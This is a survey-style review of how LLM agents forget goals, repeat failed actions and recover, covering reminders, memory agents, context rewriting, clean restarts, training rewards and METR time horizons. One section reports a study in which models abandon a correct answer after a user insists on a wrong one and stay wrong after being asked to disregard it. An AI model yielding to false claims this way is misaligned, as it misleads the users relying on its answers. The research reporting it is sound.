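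An exact report of the state worked much better. Serval altered one of the model's earlier replies so that its count was too high by 10. Without a reminder, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a line before each later record gave the last valid count, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, typically after one step. The same kind of line also prevented counting errors caused by irrelevant text. The model made an error in none of 20 runs with the line and in 15 of 20 without it. Neutral text of the same length was less effective.

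In these tests, the program that wrote the reminder already had the correct count. An agent has to work out its own state, and if it gets that wrong, its reminder adds another false statement to the context.

The same difficulty appears when users revise their requests. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared ways of keeping an agent up to date with the current request in 125 tasks. The average score was 0.428 with a system that tracked the request and 0.441 with a neutral recap, a difference too small to show which was better. When the researchers supplied the exact final state, the score rose to 0.551. In tasks like these, repeating the user's original words could do harm by reminding the agent of a request the user has since changed.

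### Task lists that record what is done

Some agents track their progress in a task list, which has to show which items are finished. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) describes an agent that had to delete three expense entries from a screen with many similar ones. The agent had stored the three names as a fixed list. After deleting some of the entries, it went back over parts of the screen it had already covered until it reached the limit of 100 steps. The goal was in view the whole time, but the list didn't show which entries were left.

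The proposed alternative stores a status with each item and updates it as the agent works. An agent copying three recipes into another app marked each one finished and stopped after the third. Such examples are single cases, chosen to illustrate the design.

*PM-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents remember to do things later, includes a version in which the model rewrites a list of at most five items with every action. Each item has a status and a time or event that should trigger it. The model must remove completed items immediately, which in the expense task could delete the record the agent needed.

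The measured effects of such notes are less consistent than the individual cases suggest. *AsgardBench* (2026), a set of household planning tasks, gives the model only the current and previous images, its past actions, and any list of things to remember that it has written for itself. Removing the list had mixed results, although the more capable models appeared to benefit from having it.

A stored plan can also keep an agent consistent without making it successful. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent abandoned its own plan at almost every step when the researchers removed the stored copy. However, the agent completed no tasks in these experiments, so they do not show whether following the plan would have helped.

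### Reminders at the right moment

A harness can also wait to insert a reminder until the agent is likely to need it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent called OpenDev, whose harness inserts short reminders just before decisions where the agent tends to go wrong. In early trials, its developers found that the model complied more often when the reminder arrived as a user message than as a system message. They also limit how many times some reminders can appear, so that the reminders don't create a loop.

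Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, used a second model to decide when to remind the main agent. Before each of the main agent's steps, this memory agent reads the task, the last eight messages and its own notes. It first updates the notes, which cover facts, requirements, and earlier attempts and their results. It then either writes a short reminder that applies only to the main agent's next call or writes nothing.

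With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench. When Opus 4.6 was also the main agent, its success rate rose by only 2.4 points (two tasks) on Terminal-Bench and 2.5 points on τ²-Bench. Some of Sonnet's gain may therefore come from a stronger model's judgment.

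Wu and colleagues changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-Bench.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| No reminders | 55.0% |
| Full system | 61.2% |
| Reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| Reminders without stored notes | 60.8% |
| All notes shown at every step | 58.6% |
| Mem0, a general memory system | 60.8% |

All five versions with memory or advice beat the baseline, but the differences among them are small, and the full system's score differs slightly between this comparison and the main results. Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders work best, based on an average that gives the three service domains equal weight. When every task counts equally, reminders at every step did just as well. The results support giving the agent relevant information more clearly than they support choosing when to withhold it.

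The benefit also depends on how well the memory agent performs. An untrained Qwen3.5-27B in this role lowered a larger model's average reward on a set of terminal tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training, the same memory agent raised it to 0.734. The system calls the memory agent at every step, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether using that computation for extra attempts would help more.

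*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) tested a simpler reminder and found no measurable difference. The agent, a version of Gemma 4 31B, repaired software. After each compaction of its history, the harness put the latest finding from a helper agent back into every request. The agent solved 47 of 98 tasks with this reminder and 48 without it.

The reminder led 29 to 25 on the first 48 tasks but trailed 18 to 23 on the next 50. Even without the reminder, the outcome changed on 19% of the tasks the agent ran twice. Sonnet's gain on Terminal-Bench was seven tasks out of 85, so confirming it would also take repeated runs.

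A reminder meant to make up for lost history can also cause the harness to discard history more often, because the reminder and its supporting tools take up room in the context. On one of the platforms that Renor used, they increased the typical first request from 2,311 to 3,966 tokens, and the number of compactions over 16 tasks rose from 23 to 45.

### Training an agent to use its goal and history

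Training can strengthen the goal's influence without adding text to the context. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for depending on its goal and history at steps where it seems to be neglecting them.

To find those steps, they run each task several times and group together the moments when the agent faced the same situation. They then compare the entropy *H* of the agent's output at each step with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for its group:

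$$H_n = \frac{H-\mu}{\sigma}$$

An agent may be uncertain simply because it has many reasonable options, so the method compares steps within a group and flags those where $H_n$ is unusually high or low. In tests on ALFWorld and WebShop, the flagged steps tended to be worse actions, and the goal and history influenced them less.

For each flagged step, the method then compares the model's output with and without the goal *g* and history *h*. The system prompt *p* and current observation *s* stay the same:

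$$R = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(a \mid p,g,h,s)\;\|\;\pi(a \mid p,s)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how different the two probability distributions are. It is zero if removing the goal and history changes nothing, and the reward increases as it grows. A separate penalty stops the model from increasing the reward by behaving strangely when the goal and history are missing.

Qi and colleagues compared this with GiGPO, a training method that also scores individual steps but has no such reward. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, success on ALFWorld rose from 86.7% to 92.2%, and on WebShop from 65.0% to 69.0%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved by 6.1 and 4.8 points, respectively. On search questions, where the agent had at most four turns, the average gain was only about one point. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the shorter runs, which give the agent less chance to lose track.

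They also tested the reward with only the goal or only the history removed from the comparison prompt. Success on ALFWorld was 89.0% when only the goal was removed and 90.9% when only the history was removed, compared with 92.2% when both were. The gap between the first two is close to the variation between training runs, but neglecting the history seems to matter at least as much as neglecting the goal.

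This reward increases the influence of the history, whether good or bad. An agent that copies a failed action also depends on its history, so the training relies on the ordinary reward for completing the task to discourage copying.

### What a reminder can and cannot fix

A reminder is most useful when the agent already has the information it needs but is about to act against it. In one airline task that Wu and colleagues examined, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the agent's records showed an ordinary membership. The agent paid compensation based on the claim when it had no reminders, whereas in the run with reminders, the memory agent told it to rely on the records. A reminder of the goal might also have helped an agent in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that identified the actress it needed in its first search and then searched for the same film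 three more times.

Restating the question or goal is less likely to help when the agent can already state the rule it is breaking, as the models in Kruthof's test of research briefs usually could. A reminder the agent writes itself also won't correct a misreading of the task, because the agent will restate its mistaken version. Reminders have little effect on copying either, at least in the small models Gumaan tested, where a "do not repeat" instruction barely changed the probability of a repeat.

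Some agents don't stop after they have done what the user asked. In two of Renor's runs with the reminder, the agent submitted its repair successfully, then submitted the same repair 441 more times in one run and 385 in the other. A similar loop occurred in a run without the reminder. The harness ended a run only when the model wrote a reply without calling a tool. Renor plans to fix this by ending the run after the first successful submission.

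## Is it better to rewrite the history or to start afresh?

A reminder adds text to the context but leaves every failed attempt in place. A harness can also change the history itself, either by rewriting it as the agent works or by discarding it and restarting the agent from the original question. Rewriting keeps what the agent has learned but may carry a mistake into the new version, while a clean restart removes the mistake along with everything the agent learned.

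### A second model that maintains the history

*ARC* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits a web-search agent into two models. The actor searches and reads pages, and the context manager only maintains the context that the actor reads.

At each turn, the actor reads the question *Q*, a checklist *L* of objectives and progress, a memory *M* that summarizes earlier turns, and the full text of the latest turn *I*, including its reasoning, action and result. From these it produces its next reasoning *r* and action *a*:

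$$(r_t, a_t) \sim \pi(Q, L_{t-1}, M_{t-1}, I_{t-1})$$

Meanwhile, the context manager adds the latest turn to the memory:

$$M_t = \mathrm{Summarize}(Q, L_{t-1}, M_{t-1}, I_{t-1})$$

This routine update does not change older entries. The latest turn stays in the context word for word until the summary replaces it, so the actor sees each search result in full once.

During every update, the manager also checks for problems such as stalled progress, a contradiction or pointless repetition. If it finds any, it rereads the question, the old checklist, the new memory and the latest turn, then revises the memory and the checklist together. In this step it can merge entries, remove outdated assumptions and change priorities.

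One test question asked for a television show from three half-remembered events: two characters with the same first name stand near a bathroom, someone exploits an Asian man for three months, and someone notes that the vending machines are full of meats. The agent began with the exploitation clue, settled on the Japanese reality show *Susunu! Denpa Shōnen*, and spent several turns trying to confirm it. At turn 8, the manager intervened. The new memory recorded that repeated searches had found no clear support for the show and that it was probably wrong. The new checklist directed the agent to search scripted comedies and use the vending machine clue. At turn 31, the agent correctly answered *Community*.

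The revised memory recorded which show had been rejected and why, so the agent had a reason not to search for it again. But this is a single chosen case, and the agent's final evidence for the bathroom clue was only that such scenes were typical of the series.

### How much did the rewriting contribute?

Yao and colleagues compared ARC with ReAct, which keeps the whole history, and with the method from *ReSum* (2025), which compresses the history into one summary when it nears the context limit. The table gives accuracy on GAIA and on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard questions about the Chinese web.

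| Actor | GAIA: ReAct | GAIA: ReSum | GAIA: ARC | BrowseComp-ZH: ReAct | BrowseComp-ZH: ReSum | BrowseComp-ZH: ARC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 14.7% | 24.6% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.5% | 27.3% | 34.9% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 27.3% | 44.6% | 11.1% | 10.7% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.7% | 67.1% | 69.1% | 37.7% | 45.7% | 51.7% |

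GPT-OSS-120B was the context manager for every actor, so the smaller actors had a much larger model processing their results at each turn. This matters least for DeepSeek-V3.2, which outperformed GPT-OSS-120B as a context manager on all three tests that compared them. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the actor, ARC beat ReSum by 2 points on GAIA and 6 on BrowseComp-ZH, but trailed it by about a point on HotpotQA.

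The choice of manager affected accuracy more than the method did. With Qwen2.5-32B as the actor and GPT-OSS-120B as the manager, ARC raised GAIA accuracy by 6.4 points over ReAct. Replacing the manager with DeepSeek-V3.2 added another 13.5 points, and replacing it with a 14-billion-parameter model that Yao and colleagues trained for the role added 7.7.

The test conditions also favored short histories. Each agent had a context window of 32,000 tokens and at most 80 turns, and had to answer immediately when it ran out of either. ReAct fills its window fastest, so some of its failures may come from running out of room rather than from a misleading history.

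Removing parts of ARC shows which ones mattered for Qwen2.5-32B. The xBench-DeepSearch test also consists of questions that need repeated searching.

| Version | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 28.5% | 33.3% | 7.1% |
| Running summary only | 32.1% | 38.4% | 14.4% |
| Running summary and revisable checklist | 33.0% | 37.6% | 15.0% |
| Revisable checklist, no changes to memory | 26.2% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
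| Full ARC | 34.9% | 40.7% | 18.0% |

The running summary alone accounted for more than half of the gain on each test. Letting the manager correct the memory as well as the checklist added another two to three points. With a revisable checklist but no changes to the memory, the agent performed at about ReAct's level.

Frequent updates also helped. Average accuracy over three tests was 31.2% when the manager ran at every turn, 26.5% when it ran every three turns, and 24.6% when it ran only after the context reached 32,000 tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest that a late summary has to compress several turns at once and may lose a failed attempt or a small piece of evidence. By then, a wrong assumption may also have shaped the agent's later decisions.

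Other methods of shortening the history have often done harm. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 16 such methods with an unmodified agent on 40 coding, office, security and web tasks. Fourteen lowered the average score, three of them by more than 12 points. Periodic summaries scored 60.5 or 70.2 depending on a single setting, while the unmodified agent scored 67.5. The results show that compressing a history can easily lose something the agent needs, although ARC was not among the 16 methods and Wang and colleagues were proposing a method of their own.

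### Rebuilding the context or filtering the results

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, go further than ARC and build a new context for every round. It contains only the question *q*, a report $\mathcal{M}_t$ on the findings so far, and the last action with the tool's response:

$$s_t = (q, \mathcal{M}_t, \{a_{t-1}, \mathrm{TR}_{t-1}\})$$

In each round, a single model writes its reasoning, a new version of the report and the next action, and the harness discards the rest. An early mistake can reach a later round only through the report, but the model that made the mistake also writes the report.

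The context stays roughly the same size however long the agent works. With a context of 40,000 tokens, a trained agent could make up to 2,048 interactions. Its accuracy rose from 3.5% with a limit of 2 interactions to 42.5% with a limit of 2,048, mostly because it could search for longer, since few agents could answer a hard research question in two interactions. Without any training, the rebuilt context also raised the accuracy of frontier models on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, by 12.7 to 19.2 points compared with ReAct. This is better evidence than ARC's results that the form of the history matters, because the models had no help from a larger one.

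*ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change. After each search, the agent judges whether the result was useful. If it decides the result was not useful, it chooses its next action from the history without that result. During training, a separate ranking model scores how relevant each result is to the true answer, and the agent earns a reward when its judgment agrees with that score.

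Across eight question sets, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 37.7% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for the best rival method. The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 31.2%, compared with 28.8% for the best rival. When Li and colleagues left the ranking model out of the training, the smaller version scored only 25.9%. Filtering therefore seems to help only when the agent has learned to judge well.

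The training signal can misjudge results when a question takes several steps. One example asks for the birth date of the creator of the show *Saddle Rash*. The first search gave the creator's name, Loren Bouchard, but no date. The agent correctly judged the result useful and searched for Bouchard's birth date. But a score based on relevance to the final answer could mark that first result as useless. Dropping a result can also remove the evidence that the agent has already tried a search, and deletion made repeats more common in Gumaan's small model. ReSeek allows at most four tool calls per question, so such repeats have little room to appear.

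### The arithmetic of a clean restart

The simplest remedy is to remove the failed attempt entirely. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models a task as a chain of *T* tool calls that must all succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt. In later attempts the failure rate rises to ε₁, because a failed attempt is now in the context. The chances of completing a first attempt and a later one are

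$$p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T, \qquad p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

and the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$P_K = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

If the harness clears the context before each retry, every attempt has the first attempt's chance of success, and the result is $1-(1-p_0)^K$.

On a task with ten steps and an error rate of 2% per step, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If a failed attempt in the context makes errors 7.1 times as likely, the error rate per step rises to 14.2% and a retry succeeds with probability 0.858¹⁰, or about 22%. Over three attempts, the agent succeeds 89% of the time if it keeps failed attempts in the context and 99% if it removes them before each retry.

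Yang proves that a clean restart is always better in this model, but the conclusion follows directly from the assumption that ε₁ is larger than ε₀. In the model, a failed attempt only does harm. A real coding agent may have found the faulty file before it failed, and a restart would make it search for that file again.

### Contamination or harder tasks?

The factor of 7.1 comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with hidden tests. A commercial coding agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of the issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. To explain the shortfall, Yang calculates that a retry succeeds only 11.3% of the time. With an assumed eight steps per issue, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on a retry.

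Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but Yang chose the retry rate to reproduce the 81.2%, so the fit does not test the model. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of steps. The same two scores would give 3.7 with one step and nearly 8 with very many.

A simpler explanation is that the issues left after the first attempt are harder. Suppose the agent has a 93.7% chance of solving 81.2% of the issues on any attempt and no chance of solving the others. It would solve 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts, without any contamination. Verdent's two scores are consistent with both this explanation and Yang's.

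Yang's other data support the simpler explanation. Two agents, USEagent and OpenHands, made five attempts at each issue, starting afresh each time, so no failed attempt was in the context. USEagent's success rate rose from 33.2% to 49.5%, but independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. OpenHands's rose from 26.8% to 44.1%, but independent attempts would have reached 79.0%. These shortfalls are about twice Verdent's. Yang attributes them to differences in difficulty between tasks, which the model leaves out, but attributes Verdent's to contamination.

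Clearing the context may therefore increase the number of solved tasks by much less than the 21% that Yang estimates. Cheng and colleagues gave models the same problems with and without a wrong draft, and experiments like theirs are better evidence that failed attempts do harm.

### When should a harness restart a coding agent?

A restart also gives up whatever chance the current attempt still had. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, write *q* for the chance that the current attempt will succeed if it continues, and *p* for the chance that a fresh attempt will succeed with the remaining budget. A monitor orders a restart in a share τ of the attempts that would have failed and a share φ of those that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is

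$$G = (1-q)\tau p - q\phi(1-p)$$

Restarting the runs that a monitor flags as failing rescues some failures but discards some successes. Suppose half of the attempts would succeed, and the monitor classifies 90% of both successes and failures correctly. If fresh attempts never succeed, restarting lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. If they succeed 80% of the time, it raises the rate by 35 points. A monitor that is very good at spotting failing runs can therefore be useless or harmful on tasks the agent cannot solve afresh.

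Jain and Vedam used recorded attempts at issues in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, to calculate how restarting from the original files after 16 of the 30 allowed calls would affect success rates. On seven issues, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 82.9% to 85.1%, and the whole gain came from one failed attempt at one issue. The same rule lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 68.6% to 26.3%, because that model often found its solution after call 16. When 12 more issues were included, Luna's success rate was 68.2% with restarts and 68.4% without.

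They also tested a fresh context in live runs, on four issues that Luna had solved only once in 40 earlier attempts. After three invalid tool responses in a row, the harness discarded the conversation but kept the edited files. A new copy of the model received the original issue and a short summary of which files had changed.

| Outcome of 20 runs | Usual history | Fresh context after invalid responses |
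|---|---:|---:|
| Solved | 1 | 0 |
| Ended after repeated invalid responses | 18 | 0 |
| Ran out of calls | 1 | 20 |

With a fresh context, the agent failed in different ways but solved none of the issues, and the average cost rose by 57%. A difference of one success is too small to show that the reset did harm, and these issues were close to impossible for the agent anyway. The restart also wasn't clean, because any wrong edits were still in the files and the summary did not explain what was wrong with them. Jain and Vedam note that gains have been reported for another system, FailFast-RestartSmart, in which the restarted agent can inspect the old edits and decide whether to use them.

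### What happens when tool results disappear?

Removing too much history can cause the loops that a rewrite is meant to prevent. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted random parts of the history of two coding agents over 9,400 runs on 100 SWE-bench Verified issues. Both agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Immediate deletion removed the text before the agent's next step, while delayed deletion always left the last two turns intact. The table shows how many issues the agents solved when the harness deleted all content of one kind.

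| Content deleted | Mini-SWE-agent, delayed | Mini-SWE-agent, immediate | Trae agent, delayed | Trae agent, immediate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning | 74 | 75 | 72 | 77 |
| Tool output | 69 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| Whole turn | 59 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

The collapse in those columns is expected, because an agent whose tool output disappears immediately never sees the results of its actions. When Trae agent lost whole turns this way, it spent every run requesting the same directory listing until it reached the 200-turn limit.

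Milder deletion also had a drawback. It made runs longer, which a success rate alone does not show. When the harness immediately removed three-quarters of the tool results, Trae agent still solved 66 issues, but its typical run was 4.5 times as long. When the harness removed all tool output after a delay, neither agent solved significantly fewer issues, but typical runs were 19% longer for Mini-SWE-agent and 73% longer for Trae agent.

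Much of the work was rereading the same files. When the harness deleted some results and kept others, the agents went back for the deleted ones 1.5 to 5 times as often as the kept ones. In runs without deletion, the typical gap before an agent reread something was 6 turns for Mini-SWE-agent and 12 for Trae agent, so protecting only the last two turns from deletion leaves out many results the agent will want again.

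It also mattered whether the agent could tell that something was missing. When the harness immediately removed half of the results in full and left a note in place of each, Trae agent solved 73 issues. When it instead removed half of the tokens in every result, the agent solved 29. In some runs, the agent mistook the remaining fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted text at random, so a harness that chooses well what to delete should do better. Changing earlier turns would still add a cost, because it stops the server from reusing its computation. When reused computation was discounted, delayed deletion was not cheaper than leaving the history alone in any of the 42 comparisons, and it was significantly more expensive in 26.

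### Which reasoning can the agent lose?

Deleting reasoning was much safer than deleting tool output, as long as the latest reasoning was kept. Deleting all reasoning immediately doubled the length of Mini-SWE-agent's typical run, while delaying the deletion lengthened it by only 11%.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a conclusion is lost when the harness deletes the agent's reasoning if it exists only there. Once the agent has written the conclusion into code or a file, or a tool has returned it, the reasoning only duplicates it. In a controlled test, keeping only the latest reasoning preserved the full score of 0.872, whereas deleting only the latest lowered it to 0.760. In another, clearing the reasoning after the agent had saved the relevant code left the score unchanged.

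They also hid an error message that the agent had already received, and the agent ran another command and got the same error. When the message was visible, the agent went straight to editing the code. Keeping the record of a failure can therefore prevent a repeat, as it did in the larger models that Woo and colleagues tested.

Wang and colleagues' method removes reasoning but keeps every action and result. After each step, a small model measures how predictable each block of the agent's new reasoning is, and the harness replaces the most predictable 80% of the blocks with a short marker. On 260 tasks, the average score rose from 69.9 to 71.8 and token use fell by 18.5%.

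The average is misleading, however, because the score on security tasks rose from 47.8 to 70.7 while the scores on coding, office and web tasks all fell. Without the security tasks, the average falls from about 76.5 to 72.1. Coding scores fell the most, by 6.4 points, so predictable reasoning is sometimes needed.

### Telling a model to disregard a mistake

A harness could leave a false statement in the history and tell the model to ignore it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested this with seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests. In each conversation, a user insisted several times on the same wrong answer. The conversation then included one of several attempts to undo the effect.

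In one example, a user asked a model whether toads are frogs. The model first answered correctly that they technically are, then changed its answer after the user insisted that the two are different species. When the user asked it to ignore the earlier preference and rely on facts, it still gave the wrong answer.

Shnaidman counted a model as restored on a test if its answers and their probabilities returned almost to what they were without the false claims. Seven models each took two tests, which gives 14 cases.

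| Attempt to undo the false claims | Cases restored |
|---|---:|
| User asks the model to ignore them | 2 of 14 |
| User admits that they were wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System instruction warns about them | 2 of 14 |
| Model verifies the answer itself | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Statement of the task and facts replaces the conversation | 12 of 14 |
| Harness removes the false claims | 14 of 14 |

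The result in the last row is almost guaranteed, since removing the claims nearly recreates the original prompt. The rows above it are more useful because they show that a rewrite can remove most of the influence without emptying the context. But in the five cases with the largest effects, removing the two most insistent messages still left the false answer 28 percentage points more likely than without the conversation.

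Conversation length does not explain these results. Neutral conversations left the probability of the wrong answer almost unchanged, as did deleting all the insistent messages. The history also contained the models' own replies, which often agreed with the user, so the effect may come partly from the models staying consistent with their earlier answers. An agent that has defended a wrong idea for several turns also has its own replies supporting that idea in its history.

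Adding trusted evidence worked without deleting the false claims. When Shnaidman added a block of verified information, accuracy across all the models was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% when the models were asked to ignore the claims. The block came from the tests' reference answers, so it nearly gave the models the answers. An agent would have to find evidence of that quality with its tools.

### What a rewritten history must keep

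None of these experiments compares a good rewrite with a clean restart on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, but they suggest when each is likely to work. A clean restart suits a task that the agent has a fair chance of solving from the beginning, when the failed attempt has produced little worth saving. It also has to restore any files the agent changed, because clearing the context leaves the old mistakes in those files. Rewriting suits a long search or repair in which the agent has already established facts that would take a lot of work to find again.

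A rewritten history should keep the user's question word for word, including its constraints, because summaries tend to drop them. The harness can copy the question in directly, as IterResearch does, instead of relying on a model to reproduce it.

It should also keep verified results and their sources, so that the agent can find the full text again. Anything unconfirmed should be labelled as such. The latest turns should stay intact until the agent has used them, and a note should mark whatever the harness removes. One way to choose which steps to save is to filter a wrong draft against a strategy written without seeing that draft, as Cheng and colleagues did.

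Finally, the agent needs a diagnosis of the failure that covers what it tried, what happened, and what would have to change before it tries again. A description is usually safer than the failed attempt itself, which the agent may copy. If the agent should stop, as after the permission errors in Woo and colleagues' tests, the diagnosis has to include that too.

The diagnosis should not list everything still unproven. *ReSum* avoids asking its summarizer to list gaps in the evidence because such a list could trap the agent in repeated self-verification.

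## Do the strongest current agents still have these problems?

The strongest agents of late 2026 can complete long tasks, at least when the goal is clear and a program can check the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

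### What a long time horizon shows

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR usually calculates it by running an agent six times on each task, fitting a curve that relates its success rate to the time people took, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete, not how long it works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, so an agent's history on a long task may be much shorter than the human time suggests. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

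Time horizons of several hours show that long runs don't inevitably fail as their history accumulates. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems are independent. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent that always lost the original question, or always repeated its failed fixes, could not complete half of these tasks.

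Suppose a run takes 500 steps and each step has the same small chance of ruining it. To succeed half the time, the agent must keep that chance below $1 - 0.5^{1/500}$, or about 0.14%. It can make mistakes much more often than this if it repairs nearly all of them.

The horizon doesn't show why the other half of the runs fail, but METR's results for GPT-5 are a clue. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result in all six runs. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore depended on the task rather than on random slips during a long run. Loops could still have caused some of them, since an agent may get stuck at the same point every time.

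The horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a bigger advance than raising it from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

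### Less tidy work

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They are self-contained, with precise instructions and automatic scoring, so an agent can always return to a clear statement of what counts as success. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole work instead of an automatic scorer.

The November update added some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

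Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. Naam starts from an estimate that the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The comparable figures for real tasks are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data on its internal use and 9 minutes from Google's, which makes the estimate 133 and 177 times longer. But the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of AI capability, not one of METR's measurements. When Naam matched the models on each side of the comparison, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

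None of these results identifies the cause of the failures. A model that still has the request in its context and repeats no steps may design a useless evaluation because it has poor judgment about research. Agents may also fail because real requests are often vague or impossible. Poor results on open-ended work are a reason not to generalize from METR's time horizons, but they are not evidence that the agents looped or forgot the question.

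### Counting failures

Studies that examine the records of failed runs come closer to identifying why agents fail. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, regardless of how many the agent took. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars takes at least eight actions, so its length is eight.

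They then lengthened the operating system and database tasks by adding necessary steps, such as permission checks. They lengthened the website and robot tasks by joining several separate tasks into one. Joining tasks mostly tests whether an agent can keep several goals apart, which is a different skill from working through METR's long chain of dependent fixes.

A robot agent could move one block reliably but failed completely when a task needed three moves in sequence, while web agents coped with a similar number of steps, so the number of steps did not determine when agents broke down. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors came to dominate the failures. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger base models won't be enough and that agents need better planning, memory and control. METR's later results don't settle whether they are right, because both models and harnesses have improved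 since.

A language model assigned the causes, using seven categories:

- a change in the environment that the agent missed
- a misunderstood instruction
- a false assumption
- a planning error
- an accumulation of earlier errors
- a limit of the agent's memory
- catastrophic forgetting, which includes losing a constraint

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against human judgments on 40 runs. Agreement, measured by κ (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.84 between people and the model but only 0.61 between one person and another, so the categories leave considerable room for interpretation. A judge reading the record can see that an agent broke a constraint, but not whether the constraint had lost its influence or something else outweighed it.

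Loops have no category of their own, so a count by category would not reveal them. For example, a database agent that assumes every table has a creation-date column and repeatedly invents similar column names is an example of a false assumption, while a robot that keeps dropping a block without looking at it again is an example of a missed change. The measure of task length is also designed to exclude repetition, because an agent that takes 50 actions on a simple task by failing over and over is not performing a long task.

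A 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues includes a category for repeated steps, but it covers multi-agent systems, and Wang and colleagues point out that it is aimed at coordination between agents. In such a system, an agent may repeat a step because another agent never passed on the result. That counts as repetition, but it is a different fault from repeating a failed call whose error message is in the agent's own context.

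Even a good count of loops among failed runs would not show how often agents loop. Suppose an older agent fails 400 of 1,000 tasks and loops in 60 of those failed runs, while a newer agent fails 100 of the same tasks and loops in 25. The share of failures with a loop rises from 15% to 25%, but failed runs with a loop fall from 6% to 2.5% of all tasks. Sinha and colleagues' estimates of how often earlier errors led to more errors are also shares of failures. Such counts also miss loops in runs that eventually succeed, which waste time and money.

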